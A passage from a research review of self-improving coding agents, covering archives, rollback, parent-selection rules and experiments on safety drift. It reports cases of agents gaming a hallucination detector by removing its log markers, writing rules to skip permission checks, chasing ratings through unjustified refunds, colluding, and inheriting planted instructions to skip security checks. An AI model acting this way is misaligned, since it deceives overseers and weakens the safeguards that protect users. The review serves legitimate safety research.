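The search would return to the founder about once in 15 choices, which is much better than never returning. But it would do so to add variety, and in more than half of its choices it would build on one of the two versions that skip the most checks.

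After the system picks a parent, a separate language model (OpenAI's o1) reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer, and the parent then makes the change to its own code.

Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects, the child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, bringing the total to 200. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, a child that solves more than 40% of the first 10 tasks moves on to a second and final stage of 50 tasks.

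The archive admits any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores far below its parent. The system discards the rest. This rule would also admit an agent that had raised its score by cheating, as one did in a side experiment of the same project. The agent cannot change the archive or the lottery that selects parents, because both lie outside the code it may edit.

### What the archive added

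Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that used simpler rules to choose parents. One always chose the latest agent that could still edit code, and another always chose the agent with the best score so far. This second rule imitates SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. It amounts to strict rollback, because the search returns to the best agent whenever a child fails to beat it.

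| Rule for choosing the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| (Founder, before any search) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Any version in the archive, by lottery | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, 80 attempts at self-modification achieved almost nothing. This was probably because ordinary bad edits left the agent working but worse, and every later version inherited them. The agents didn't fail by destroying themselves, since even the simplest rule skipped children that could no longer edit code. Going back to the best version added about 16 points on each benchmark. Keeping weaker versions available as parents added about 10 more on SWE-bench and 8 more on Polyglot.

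The 16-point step is large and appears on both benchmarks, so it is probably real. The evidence for the second step is weaker. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give only one figure for each simpler rule. The SWE-bench comparison may also be uneven, because an agent had to solve more than 40% of 60 tasks before it got the larger test. If the 39.7% comes from 60 tasks and the 50.0% from 200, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a 10-point gap isn't very convincing by itself. On Polyglot, with 50 tasks each, the standard error is about 9 points. Noise is a less likely explanation because both gaps are in the same direction and the three full runs agreed closely.

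The best agent's score of 38.0% is probably inflated, because it comes from 50 tasks that the search also used to pick winners. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the same agent solved 30.7% while the founder stayed at about 14%, so the gain falls from 24 points to 16.5. Zhang and colleagues tested only the founder and the winner on the full benchmark, so the gaps between the rules might shrink there too.

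On SWE-bench, some of the improvement clearly carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, the founder solved 19.0% of tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the search had tested agents with the small model o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues switched to stronger models, the best agent beat the founder by only about one point.

Another experiment kept the archive but had the founder write every edit. It reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, a gain of 19 points, and 28.0% on Polyglot. This design is attractive for safety because the part of the system that makes the changes can't degrade. Giving up the last 11 points on SWE-bench might be reasonable in some settings, although progress under this rule levelled off early.

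All these scores are now out of date. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a 2026 system that reached 78.3% on the 60-task SWE-bench set and 93.3% on Polyglot. The differences between the rules are still informative, but nobody has shown that they are as large with current models. A stronger model may make fewer bad edits, which would leave less for an archive to repair.

### What a run costs

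One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in model fees. A run with the latest-version rule, or with the founder writing every edit, cost about $10,000. The simpler methods had less than half the budget, which makes the comparison a little unfair to them. But the latest-version rule had stalled, so another $12,000 probably would not have helped it much.

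The full system, with its archive, cost about $730 for each point of improvement on SWE-bench, compared with about $3,300 under the latest-version rule. Having the founder write every edit cost less, about $530 a point, but gained only 19 points in total.

Storing old versions costs almost nothing, since each is a small collection of text files. The main expense is testing. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Only about 41 of the 80 child agents (51.3%) could edit code, and testing those 41 on 60 tasks each would cost about $14,000, most of the total bill. With o3-mini on Polyglot, 60 tasks cost about $5. The choice of tasks and model therefore affects the cost far more than the archive does.

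The search wasted fairly little effort on the 39 or so failed children, because their failure showed within the first 10 tasks. The two simpler methods did worse, with only 32.5% of their children able to edit code. Sudden, total loss of ability is evidently very common in this kind of search and very easy to catch.

### When a worse version is worth keeping

In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, yet their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A rule that deleted any agent scoring below its parent would have ended this lineage at iteration 4.

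Two dips in one run don't prove that temporary losses are necessary. The search might have found another route, and either dip could have been chance variation in the test. But chance dips would also be a reason to avoid strict deletion, because the rule would have discarded a sound version. In He's analysis of the public logs, a typical edit fixed about 7 tasks and broke about 6. If each of those 13 changes were independently a fix or a break with these odds, about two in five such edits would produce a child that scored below its parent. Only about one lineage in 12 would get through five such edits without a dip.

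Allowing small drops would save many of these lineages, but it would also allow a slow decline. No test can show, when a drop happens, whether it will lead to something better. The success-story algorithm deals with this by waiting longer before evaluating a change, but the learner keeps using the worse version in the meantime.

An archive is a better solution because it separates the version in use from the versions that may become parents. Operators can take a regressed version out of use at once and still let the search build on it. Keeping rejected versions in an archive as possible parents might also recover some of the improvements that a strict gate like the one in *SGM* (2025) misses, though the gate's guarantee would then cover only the version in use.

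This separation is easy in a laboratory, where weak versions run in a sandbox and only the final agent matters. Like Schmidhuber's learner, an agent that modifies itself while it works for customers has one continuous life, in which every drop in performance counts. To benefit from an archive, the agent's operators would have to test the weaker branches elsewhere, on tasks that resemble the real work.

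### Judging a parent by its descendants

If a worse version can be a good parent, an agent's own score may be a poor guide to choosing parents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well the score predicts the performance of an agent's descendants. After a search had finished, they correlated the score the search had used to judge each agent in the tree with the best score that any of its descendants reached. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first score predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't predict it at all.

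For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's own score and how well its best descendant did was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA it was 0.44 and 0.27. An agent's own score therefore accounted for roughly 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's performance. Some of this weakness must come from noise in the scores, but the search has to use the same noisy scores.

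Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its whole *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It pools their test results:

$$\text{clade score} = \frac{\text{tasks solved by the whole clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by the whole clade}}.$$

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its three children solve 8 of 20 each, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its three children solve 12 of 20 each. A scores higher itself, but its clade (A and its children) has solved 36 of 80 tasks (45%), while B's has solved 44 of 80 (55%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually build on B. It chooses by a lottery that favours high clade scores and gives clades with few results a better chance than their scores alone would.

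The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. By the Huxley-Gödel Machine's formula, 800 single-task tests are enough for about 55 agents. Giving each agent 60 tasks would use up those tests after 13 agents.

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same language models and a limit of 800 single-task tests. The correlations in the table give more weight to agents with more test results.

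| System | Correlation with best descendant (SWE-bench, Polyglot) | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | – | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 0.44, 0.27 | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29, 0.38 | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78, 0.63 | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

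With the weighting, the clade score looks like a much better predictor, but without it, its lead on SWE-bench is small, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated the clade score.

The final scores are also close, since the difference between 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks is only two tasks. The reduction in computing hours is large, a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot, but part of it comes from running many tests and edits in parallel without waiting for the slowest. Any archive-based search could do the same, whatever its rule for choosing parents.

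A longer run gives better evidence that the method works, but not that it beats the others. Using 8,000 single-task tests across all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the gain was 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

After 360 of its 800 tests on SWE-bench, SICA kept producing prompts too long for the language model to read. A search that always returns to one best version may be especially prone to getting stuck like this, because if that version has a fault, every new attempt starts with it.

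Judging a version by its descendants has a safety drawback, because a version would get credit for higher scores that its descendants achieved by learning to skip permission checks. The founder's clade includes every agent in the tree, so its clade score is no evidence of how the founder itself behaves.

### How much of the search the agent may edit

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into a proposed improvement, and the agent can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A *hyperagent* contains one part that does the tasks and another that rewrites the agent, and it may edit both. It can also read the whole archive of earlier versions and their results.

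This project provides the best test so far of what an archive adds, because it ran each method five times. One set of runs covered two kinds of task, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. The table shows the median score on tasks the search had not used, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
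| Founder | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Hyperagents with an archive | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

The intervals with and without an archive don't overlap in either task. The founder scored zero on paper review only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, but the typical run without an archive never overcame even that problem. The wide intervals suggest that a few runs did well, so an archive seems to raise the typical score and make success depend much less on luck.

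Hyperagents also used the archive to identify what had gone wrong. Some wrote tools to track scores across versions. In one run, an agent stored a note that its accuracy on paper review had fallen from 61% to 52% because an earlier correction had gone too far, and the next change tightened the criteria again. This is a kind of regression check that nobody had programmed, but like the human-made checks, it used only the measured scores.

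In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent change the tests, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. They say this was for safety, to prevent cheating and to keep comparisons between runs fair. They also report a preliminary trial in which the agent could change the rule for choosing parents, which they consider a promising direction.

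Even a fixed rule for choosing parents can make old versions hard to reach. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents at random, with odds that depend on how each agent's score compares with 50%. The hyperagent version instead compares each score with the average of the three best so far. Suppose that average is 70% and the founder scores 20%. Under the old rule, an agent at 70% is about 19 times as likely to become a parent as a founder with the same number of children, and the new rule raises this to about 75 times. The founder stays in the archive, but a run of 80 or 100 rounds may well never choose it as a parent again.

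An agent that could edit the rule might stop old versions from being chosen at random as parents, even without a bad motive. Returning to a weak early version usually looks like wasted effort, so a search that rewards quick improvement would favour dropping it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) borrows the rule based on scores and numbers of children but already excludes versions that crashed during testing, for this same reason. A version that can't run is rarely a useful parent, so this exclusion seems harmless, but the same reasoning could extend to versions that are merely slow or cautious.

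SICA's agent edits its own full Python codebase, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps the clade-based lottery of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but also evolves the AI reviewers that help to judge the agents. In one run, the system replaced its reviewer three times before it produced the winning agent. Better reviewers may well find better agents, but scores from the first and fourth reviewers don't measure quite the same thing. To find out whether version 40 is better than version 1, operators would have to take both from the archive and test them again with the same reviewer.

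## Experiments on drift: when scores rise and safety falls

The archives described so far rank agents by ability. If self-modification makes an agent less safe while its score holds or rises, such an archive will favour the less safe version, both for use and as a parent of new agents. Several research groups have measured how safely agents behave before and after they change themselves, and a few have also measured ability.

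### A perfect score with the fault still there

In the Darwin Gödel Machine project, a bad version reached the top of the ranking. The project's agents sometimes hallucinated tool use, reporting results from a tool they had never run. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve this fault away by scoring each new agent with a detector that relied on certain markers in the agent's logs.

One version, node 114, got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the detector used to find hallucinations, but the fault remained. Node 96 actually reduced the fault and scored 1.67. Pu and colleagues report that the detector was hidden from the agent, but the agent could still edit the logging code that the detector depended on.

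Node 114 has the highest score, so a rule such as "return to the best version" would return to it. The archive was still useful as a record because it held the exact code change behind each version, which let people see what node 114 had done. It also kept node 96, which a system that stores only its top scorer would have thrown away.

This was objective hacking and not drift, and a detector that the agent couldn't interfere with would have prevented it.

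### Safety before and after self-modification

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order of their steps). They often tested coding agents with a set of 160 requests for malicious software, and recorded how often the agents refused and how often they produced the software.

One of these agents, SE-Agent, worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down general strategies from its attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed the same throughout. In another test, a program called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving the workflow of a different coding agent.

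| What changed | Response to malicious requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory, 3 rounds | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| | Complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| AFlow's workflow, 20 iterations | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| | Complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% |

Nobody had attacked these agents or shown them harmful examples. The improved workflow also looked harmless, and a human reviewer would probably have approved it. The model wrote three independent answers, and a further step combined them or chose among them. That step tended to select the most detailed answer, which is sensible for ordinary programming. For a malicious request, it selected a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message pretending to.

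Changing the weights had similar effects. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Their results on tools are less relevant to drift because there is no earlier figure for comparison. Agents made or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but they may have been unsafe from the start.

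These comparisons leave open whether the content of the new memory causes the damage or whether any longer prompt would. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored lessons only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful instructions. With a fixed memory, all seven language models carried out more of these instructions on all three safety benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues also tested five of the models with a growing memory, and then with extra instructions of the same length in place of the retrieved lessons. The table shows the averages for these five models.

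| Harmful tasks carried out | Before | With memory | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

The content of the memory clearly made the agent less safe. In a further experiment, retrieving more lessons at once made it even less safe, although each lesson was harmless. Zhao and colleagues explain that lessons from completed tasks describe how to get things done and rarely when to stop.

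Also storing examples of refusal reduced the harm, but the agent then refused harmless requests too and completed fewer ordinary tasks. An archive that ranks agents by ability would therefore tend to place the safer agent lower.

### Whether ability rises at the same time

The before-and-after comparisons above measure only safety, though AFlow's final workflow performed best on its coding benchmark. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and performance in *SEABench*. Their agent was a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. It first did a series of ordinary tasks, during which it could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then froze the agent and compared it with a copy that had never changed itself.

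Over 720 tests, the modified agents completed 47.2% of tasks and the unmodified ones 35.7%. The modified agents also broke a safety requirement in 43.9% of tests, while the unmodified ones never did. Some of these failures closely resemble the skipped permission checks in the invented lineage. Under pressure to finish quickly or completely, agents had written themselves rules to skip asking for confirmation when a task was urgent or when they were reusing a familiar procedure. One agent had built a tool that removed private details only on request, instead of by default.

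The contrast between 43.9% and zero exaggerates the effect because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the modified agent failed and the unmodified one did not. A fairer comparison uses all 3,435 attempts that each kind of agent made during the search. The modified agents failed in 32.2% of them and the unmodified ones in 24.3%. This gap of eight points is still much larger than chance would explain, but it comes from tasks written to provoke failures, so the failure rate in everyday use could be much lower.

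Some of the apparent loss of safety may be greater ability, because an agent that gives up halfway through a harmful task looks safe. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that the memory had sometimes only fixed the format of the agent's answers. The agent had already been attempting the harmful task, but its commands hadn't worked. Depending on the model, this explained 18% to 39% of the household cases and at most 17% of the website cases. These cases shouldn't be called drift, though the agent does become more dangerous.

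An archive would favour the modified agents in any case. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, an agent that scores 47.2% is about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 35.7% and has the same number of children.

### Slow decline and sudden jumps

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates slow decline with a calculation. If each generation complies with safety rules 1% less than the one before, the fraction that remains after 50 generations is

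$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

a loss of about 40%. But this is arithmetic and not a measurement, and the experiments show several different patterns.

Experiments that train a model's weights come closest to showing cumulative degradation. Shao and colleagues followed two models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. They tested the models' safety every 10 training steps for 200 steps and found a fairly steady downward trend.

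Memory can reduce safety more suddenly. In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent stayed safe for 50 rounds, then granted an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety collapsed. Each test used only 10 questions, so the size of the collapse is uncertain, but the logs make the cause fairly clear.

In Zhao and colleagues' household experiments, the share of harmful tasks that models carried out rose sharply in the first steps and then stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

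These patterns call for different archives. After a sudden jump, a snapshot from a few rounds earlier may be sound. If the damage comes in the first few steps, almost every later snapshot contains it, and an archive that deletes its oldest snapshots to save space would lose the ones most worth restoring.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents reach a tipping point after which experience overrides their training. In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems directly or pay more to use a coding tool. The researchers trained versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool when appropriate. They then gave each version up to five rounds of easy problems, which it could solve without the tool, and tested it on hard ones.

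| Easy rounds before the test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems on which the agent used the tool | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Hard problems solved | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

In the version trained by reinforcement learning, shown in the table, tool use fell by roughly a fifth to a quarter each round, which looks like steady decay rather than a tipping point. Performance on hard problems also fell, so a gate that included them could have caught the decline. Performance on easy problems hardly changed, so a gate with only those would have missed it.

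### Changed aims and lost habits

An agent can stop refusing harmful requests without acquiring new aims. If its aims have changed, it would pursue the new ones even when nobody asked it to. Both count as objective drift in the broad sense, since the agent observes fewer limits, but changed aims are more worrying because a list of forbidden requests wouldn't stop the agent from acting on them.

Most of these experiments measured lost habits. Shao and colleagues' coding agents and Zhao and colleagues' web and household agents acted harmfully when someone gave them a harmful instruction. Das and colleagues gave their agents legitimate tasks, but most failures were still in how the agents carried out the user's request, such as sharing too much information. The mathematics agent had learned to skip its tool on easy problems, where that was the better choice, and wrongly did the same on hard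 ones. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, and using the tool subtracted only 0.5 units more than working directly did, so the tool was worth using whenever it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

The customer-service agent, which may offer refunds nobody requested, is the best example of a changed aim. In a broader test, Shao and colleagues gave seven language models a record of past actions and ratings in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models chose the action with the best past ratings over the one that served the user or the business. Without the record, none of the models did so. The researchers wrote the record themselves, so the test shows that models are susceptible to misleading experience, but not how often an agent would accumulate it.

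In another experiment, Han and colleagues put agents they had trained not to collude into groups of eight. Collusion succeeded only if enough agents joined in, and after each round every agent saw what the others had done and earned. When four were enough, five of the eight colluded in the first round of one run, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. The agents did what had worked in earlier rounds, so they became safer when collusion failed.

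In one test, agents played a bargaining game in which each had to push a price up or down. Agents trained to keep to their role rarely broke it over six rounds, while untrained agents broke it increasingly often.

### Whether a closed system can keep its safety standard

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that decline is inevitable in a group of agents that learns only from itself. Let $\pi^*$ be the human standard for safe output, and let $\Theta_t$ be the complete state of the agents in round $t$. The system is isolated if the next state depends on the current state and chance, with no new input from the standard. The argument uses *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures how much someone could learn about one thing by examining another. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

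$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t).$$

In words, a new generation cannot contain more information about the standard than the last one did.

Suppose the operators' rule is either "ask before deleting files" or "delete without asking", and an outsider would consider both equally likely. If the first version of the agent always follows the operators' rule, its behaviour carries one bit of information about that rule. Suppose also that each new version has a 5% chance of reversing the behaviour it inherited. After one generation, 0.71 bits remain. After ten, only 0.09 bits remain, and the agent has about a 67% chance of following the operators' rule. Identifying the lineages that follow the wrong rule requires information from outside the system.

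The inequality is correct, but it proves less than Wang and colleagues conclude. Under it, information cannot increase but can stay the same. In the example, the full bit survives indefinitely if the chance of reversal is zero. The loss comes from copying errors, and whether an agent makes such errors has to be tested.

Carrying information about a rule is also different from following it. An agent that always does the opposite of the rule still carries the full bit, and an agent that has its rules in a file but often forgets to read them could become safer, without outside help, by learning to check the file. The argument also has a technical problem, because Wang and colleagues treat the standard as fixed. A fixed quantity has no uncertainty for the agents' state to reduce, so the mutual information would be zero throughout. The argument makes sense only if several standards are possible,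 as in the example.

Isolation can be a realistic assumption even for an agent that gets plenty of outside feedback. A coding agent, for example, is close to isolated from any standard that its tests leave out. However, an agent that can't change its language model keeps whatever the model learned about safety in its original training, even if a bad memory or instruction overrides that training.

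The second part of the argument is about how the loss might happen in practice. When agents train on a sample of their own output, they get no direct reinforcement for behaviour missing from the sample, and a rare safe behaviour can easily be missing. Wang and colleagues assume that missing behaviour, along with anything similar to it, becomes rarer in the next round. This is plausible, and it resembles Muller's ratchet, in which a population loses its best individuals by chance. But they don't prove it, and because it is an assumption about training, it hardly applies to an agent that edits its own code.

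Their experiments followed groups of agents based on the small model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. Some groups updated the model's weights, with one agent setting questions and another learning to answer them. Others exchanged views and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers tried to provoke harmful answers with 50 requests and a standard attack, and tested truthfulness with 817 questions.

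Both kinds of group became easier to attack and less truthful. In the groups that updated their weights, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The groups that used memory resisted attacks somewhat better but lost more truthfulness. These results support the claim that decline is common, but not the claim that isolation causes it, because no comparison group received outside correction. They also don't show whether the agents became more capable, since the tests covered only safety and truthfulness.

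### What returning to the founder can recover

If an archive keeps the founder's snapshot intact, the system as a whole never has less information about the safety standard than the founder had. Rolling back to the founder recovers only that information. With AFlow, rollback would restore an agent that refused only 36.3% of malicious requests. The snapshot also won't contain any rule the operators adopted after building the founder.

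None of these studies tested rollback by letting an agent drift, restoring an earlier version and measuring how much of its safety returned. The closest evidence is Zhao and colleagues' comparison, in which agents without the retrieved lessons behaved much as they had at the start. This is largely to be expected, because the weights had never changed. Deleting SE-Agent's memory should likewise restore its 99.4% refusal rate, but would also erase everything useful it had learned.

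Milder remedies kept the new abilities but restored only part of the lost safety. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, it refused 66.9% of malicious requests, up from 54.4%. For a model that had retrained itself, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the retraining. Restoring a snapshot of the original weights would have recovered more safety. In their deployment checklist, Shao and colleagues recommend rolling back to a version that has passed safety tests.

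*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) gives another reason to keep early versions. It argues that an agent could change how it learns so that human corrections affect it less and less, while still doing its tasks well. Correcting the latest version might then achieve little, whereas an earlier snapshot would still respond. The argument is mainly theoretical and matters most for agents that can change their own learning process.

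To decide when to roll back, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with the original model every so many rounds, and restoring the last verified version if they have moved too far. They would rather measure distance from the human standard, but nobody can write that standard down completely, so they use distance from the original model as a proxy. Useful improvements also increase that distance. Comparing version 6 with the original can show that it asks permission less often, but not whether the operators would mind. That information has to come from a safety test, a complaint or a reviewer.

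Das and colleagues built one such signal, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. Trained on labelled examples, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the fault was in the agent's instructions or memory, but only 55% when the fault was in a tool, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool causes harm.

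Restoring a sound version also leaves the cause of the degradation in place. If the search resumes with the same tasks and the same score, the changes that raised the score before will raise it again. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on what happens when an agent resumes changing itself after a repair.

One experiment suggests that the score has to change too. Pu and colleagues report that Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno planted tasks in a benchmark that led a hyperagent to tell its successors to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept it through further evolution on a clean benchmark, where removing it did not improve the score. It disappeared only when the researchers used a benchmark that penalised the resulting insecure code.

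## Experiments on selection: a sound version in the archive, an unsafe one in use

In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, a harmful instruction disappeared once the benchmark penalised its effects. That doesn't always happen. An agent may go on running an unsafe version after tests have exposed the fault, even when its archive holds a sound one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied how this comes about and which selection rules prevent it. (They are a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.)

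Their agents were small programs that handled requests needing permission. The tasks covered access to protected records, writing files inside a permitted folder, approval to use tools, and a simulated user's consent. A language model edited each program over many generations, usually with instructions to make it use fewer resources without weakening any permission rule. The test environment kept its own record of every action, so a program could not hide an unauthorised action or pass by refusing everything. A program is *unsafe* if it acts without permission, and *fully correct* if it never does so and completes all the permitted work.

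### A permission that went out of date

The founder asks a permission service before every protected action. In one set of tasks, asking uses 12 units and the action itself uses 1. The permission is a digital token with a version number, and looking up that number uses 1 unit. One edit makes the program store the service's answer and ask again only if the token's version number has changed. For ten requests in a row with the same token, the founder uses $10\times(12+1)=130$ units, while the edited program uses $13+9\times(1+1)=31$.

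Under the original rules this edit is sound, because any change to the permission also changes the version number. The edited program passes every test. The researchers then introduced delegation, which made a token depend on a grant higher in the chain. Suppose a manager gives an assistant access to some files, and the company later withdraws the manager's access. The assistant's token keeps its version number, so the edited program keeps using the stored answer. The founder still queries the service each time and gets the right answer.

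The edited program became unsafe when the rules changed, even though its code stayed the same. A careful reviewer might rightly have approved it before then. The founder was slower but relied on fewer assumptions about how permissions work.

### How old scores kept unsafe versions in use

Zhang and colleagues ran this task in two existing search systems, along with a similar task in which a resource could become too sensitive for an existing token. One system was OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. The other reused the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for scoring agents, updating the archive and choosing parents. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the edits. Each of the 48 runs, or *histories*, had eight iterations under the original rules, after which the researchers introduced the new rule and its tests at the same time.

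When the system used recorded scores to choose which version to run, 22 of the 48 histories had an unsafe version in use and kept it through iteration 100. All 22 of their archives held a correct alternative. In one history, the program from iteration 3 had a recorded score of 0.108 but would have scored zero on the new tests. Correct versions from iterations 9 and 13 were already in the archive but ranked lower.

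At iteration 20, the researchers copied each history, updated all the copy's scores and let the search continue. In the example, the system switched to the version from iteration 13 before the language model had written any new code. The table compares the two branches after 60 iterations. The search never saw the independent tests, which combined events in new ways.

| Result in 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
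|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original suite, updated for the new rule | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on that suite | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a change in permissions, a check on request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision about request B look current. The updated suite missed this fault because none of its tests put those events in that order.

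All 22 failures on the original suite came from the 24 histories that GPT edited, but the problem did appear with Sonnet in a further task built on Casbin, a real open-source library for managing permissions. In that task, choosing by old scores kept unsafe versions in use in 12 of 24 histories. Again, choosing by current tests left no unsafe versions in use.

Current tests also don't stop later edits from introducing new faults. On the independent tests, one history was correct at iteration 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, with different code each time.

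### Rechecking the version in use matters more than rechecking the parent

An archive supplies both the version that runs and the parent of the next edit. Zhang and colleagues tested which of these needs rechecking by running 72 histories, with a third model, Qwen3 Coder, added to the other two. The rules changed after generation 4 and the search continued to generation 10, so the parent and the version in use could be examined in 432 later generations.

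| Parent had to pass | Version in use had to pass | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Generations with an unsafe parent | Generations with an unsafe version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests | Old tests | 22 | 32 | 47 | 132 |
| New tests | Old tests | 22 | 32 | 0 | 132 |
| Old tests | New tests | 0 | 72 | 46 | 0 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Rechecking only the parent removed every unsafe parent but had no effect on how often an unsafe version ran. Rechecking only the version in use stopped all the unsafe use that these tests could detect, even though 46 generations still built on an unsafe parent. On independent tests, two histories were unsafe under that rule and none were when both were rechecked, so rechecking the parent may help a little, but two histories are too few to tell.

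In 123 of the 132 generations with an unsafe version in use, the search had already found a repair, a new proposal that passed the current tests, but the old scores prevented its adoption.

An archive with old scores was worse than no archive. In another branch of the same 72 histories, the model edited the version in use without an archive, and the gate tested that version and its children under the new rules. No generation after the change had an unsafe version in use, and all 72 histories ended fully correct. The benefits that archives showed in the search experiments therefore depend, at least for the version in use, on a score that reflects the current rules.

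Rechecking modestly raised the average number of tests per history, from 439 to about 541 (23%), and the resulting programs still needed 36.4% fewer resources to run than their founders.

These histories also show a weakness in the common rule of rolling back to the last version that passed all its tests. When the rules changed, the most recent version to have passed the full old suite was unsafe in 20 of the 72 histories and made other mistakes in 15, whereas the founder was correct in all 72.

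But a founder can become outdated too. In a separate experiment with 24 histories, a new requirement for receipts made every stored version invalid, including the founder. The only safe choice was to pause the agent until the model wrote a version that passed. This took one generation in 23 histories and two in the other.

### How long a score stays valid

Old scores can still be accurate. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 test results from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive on the same bug-fixing tasks. Only 23 of the recorded verdicts (1.19%) differed from the new ones, and seven of those differences didn't recur on a second computer. Another nine came from tests that needed a web page the researchers had deliberately blocked.

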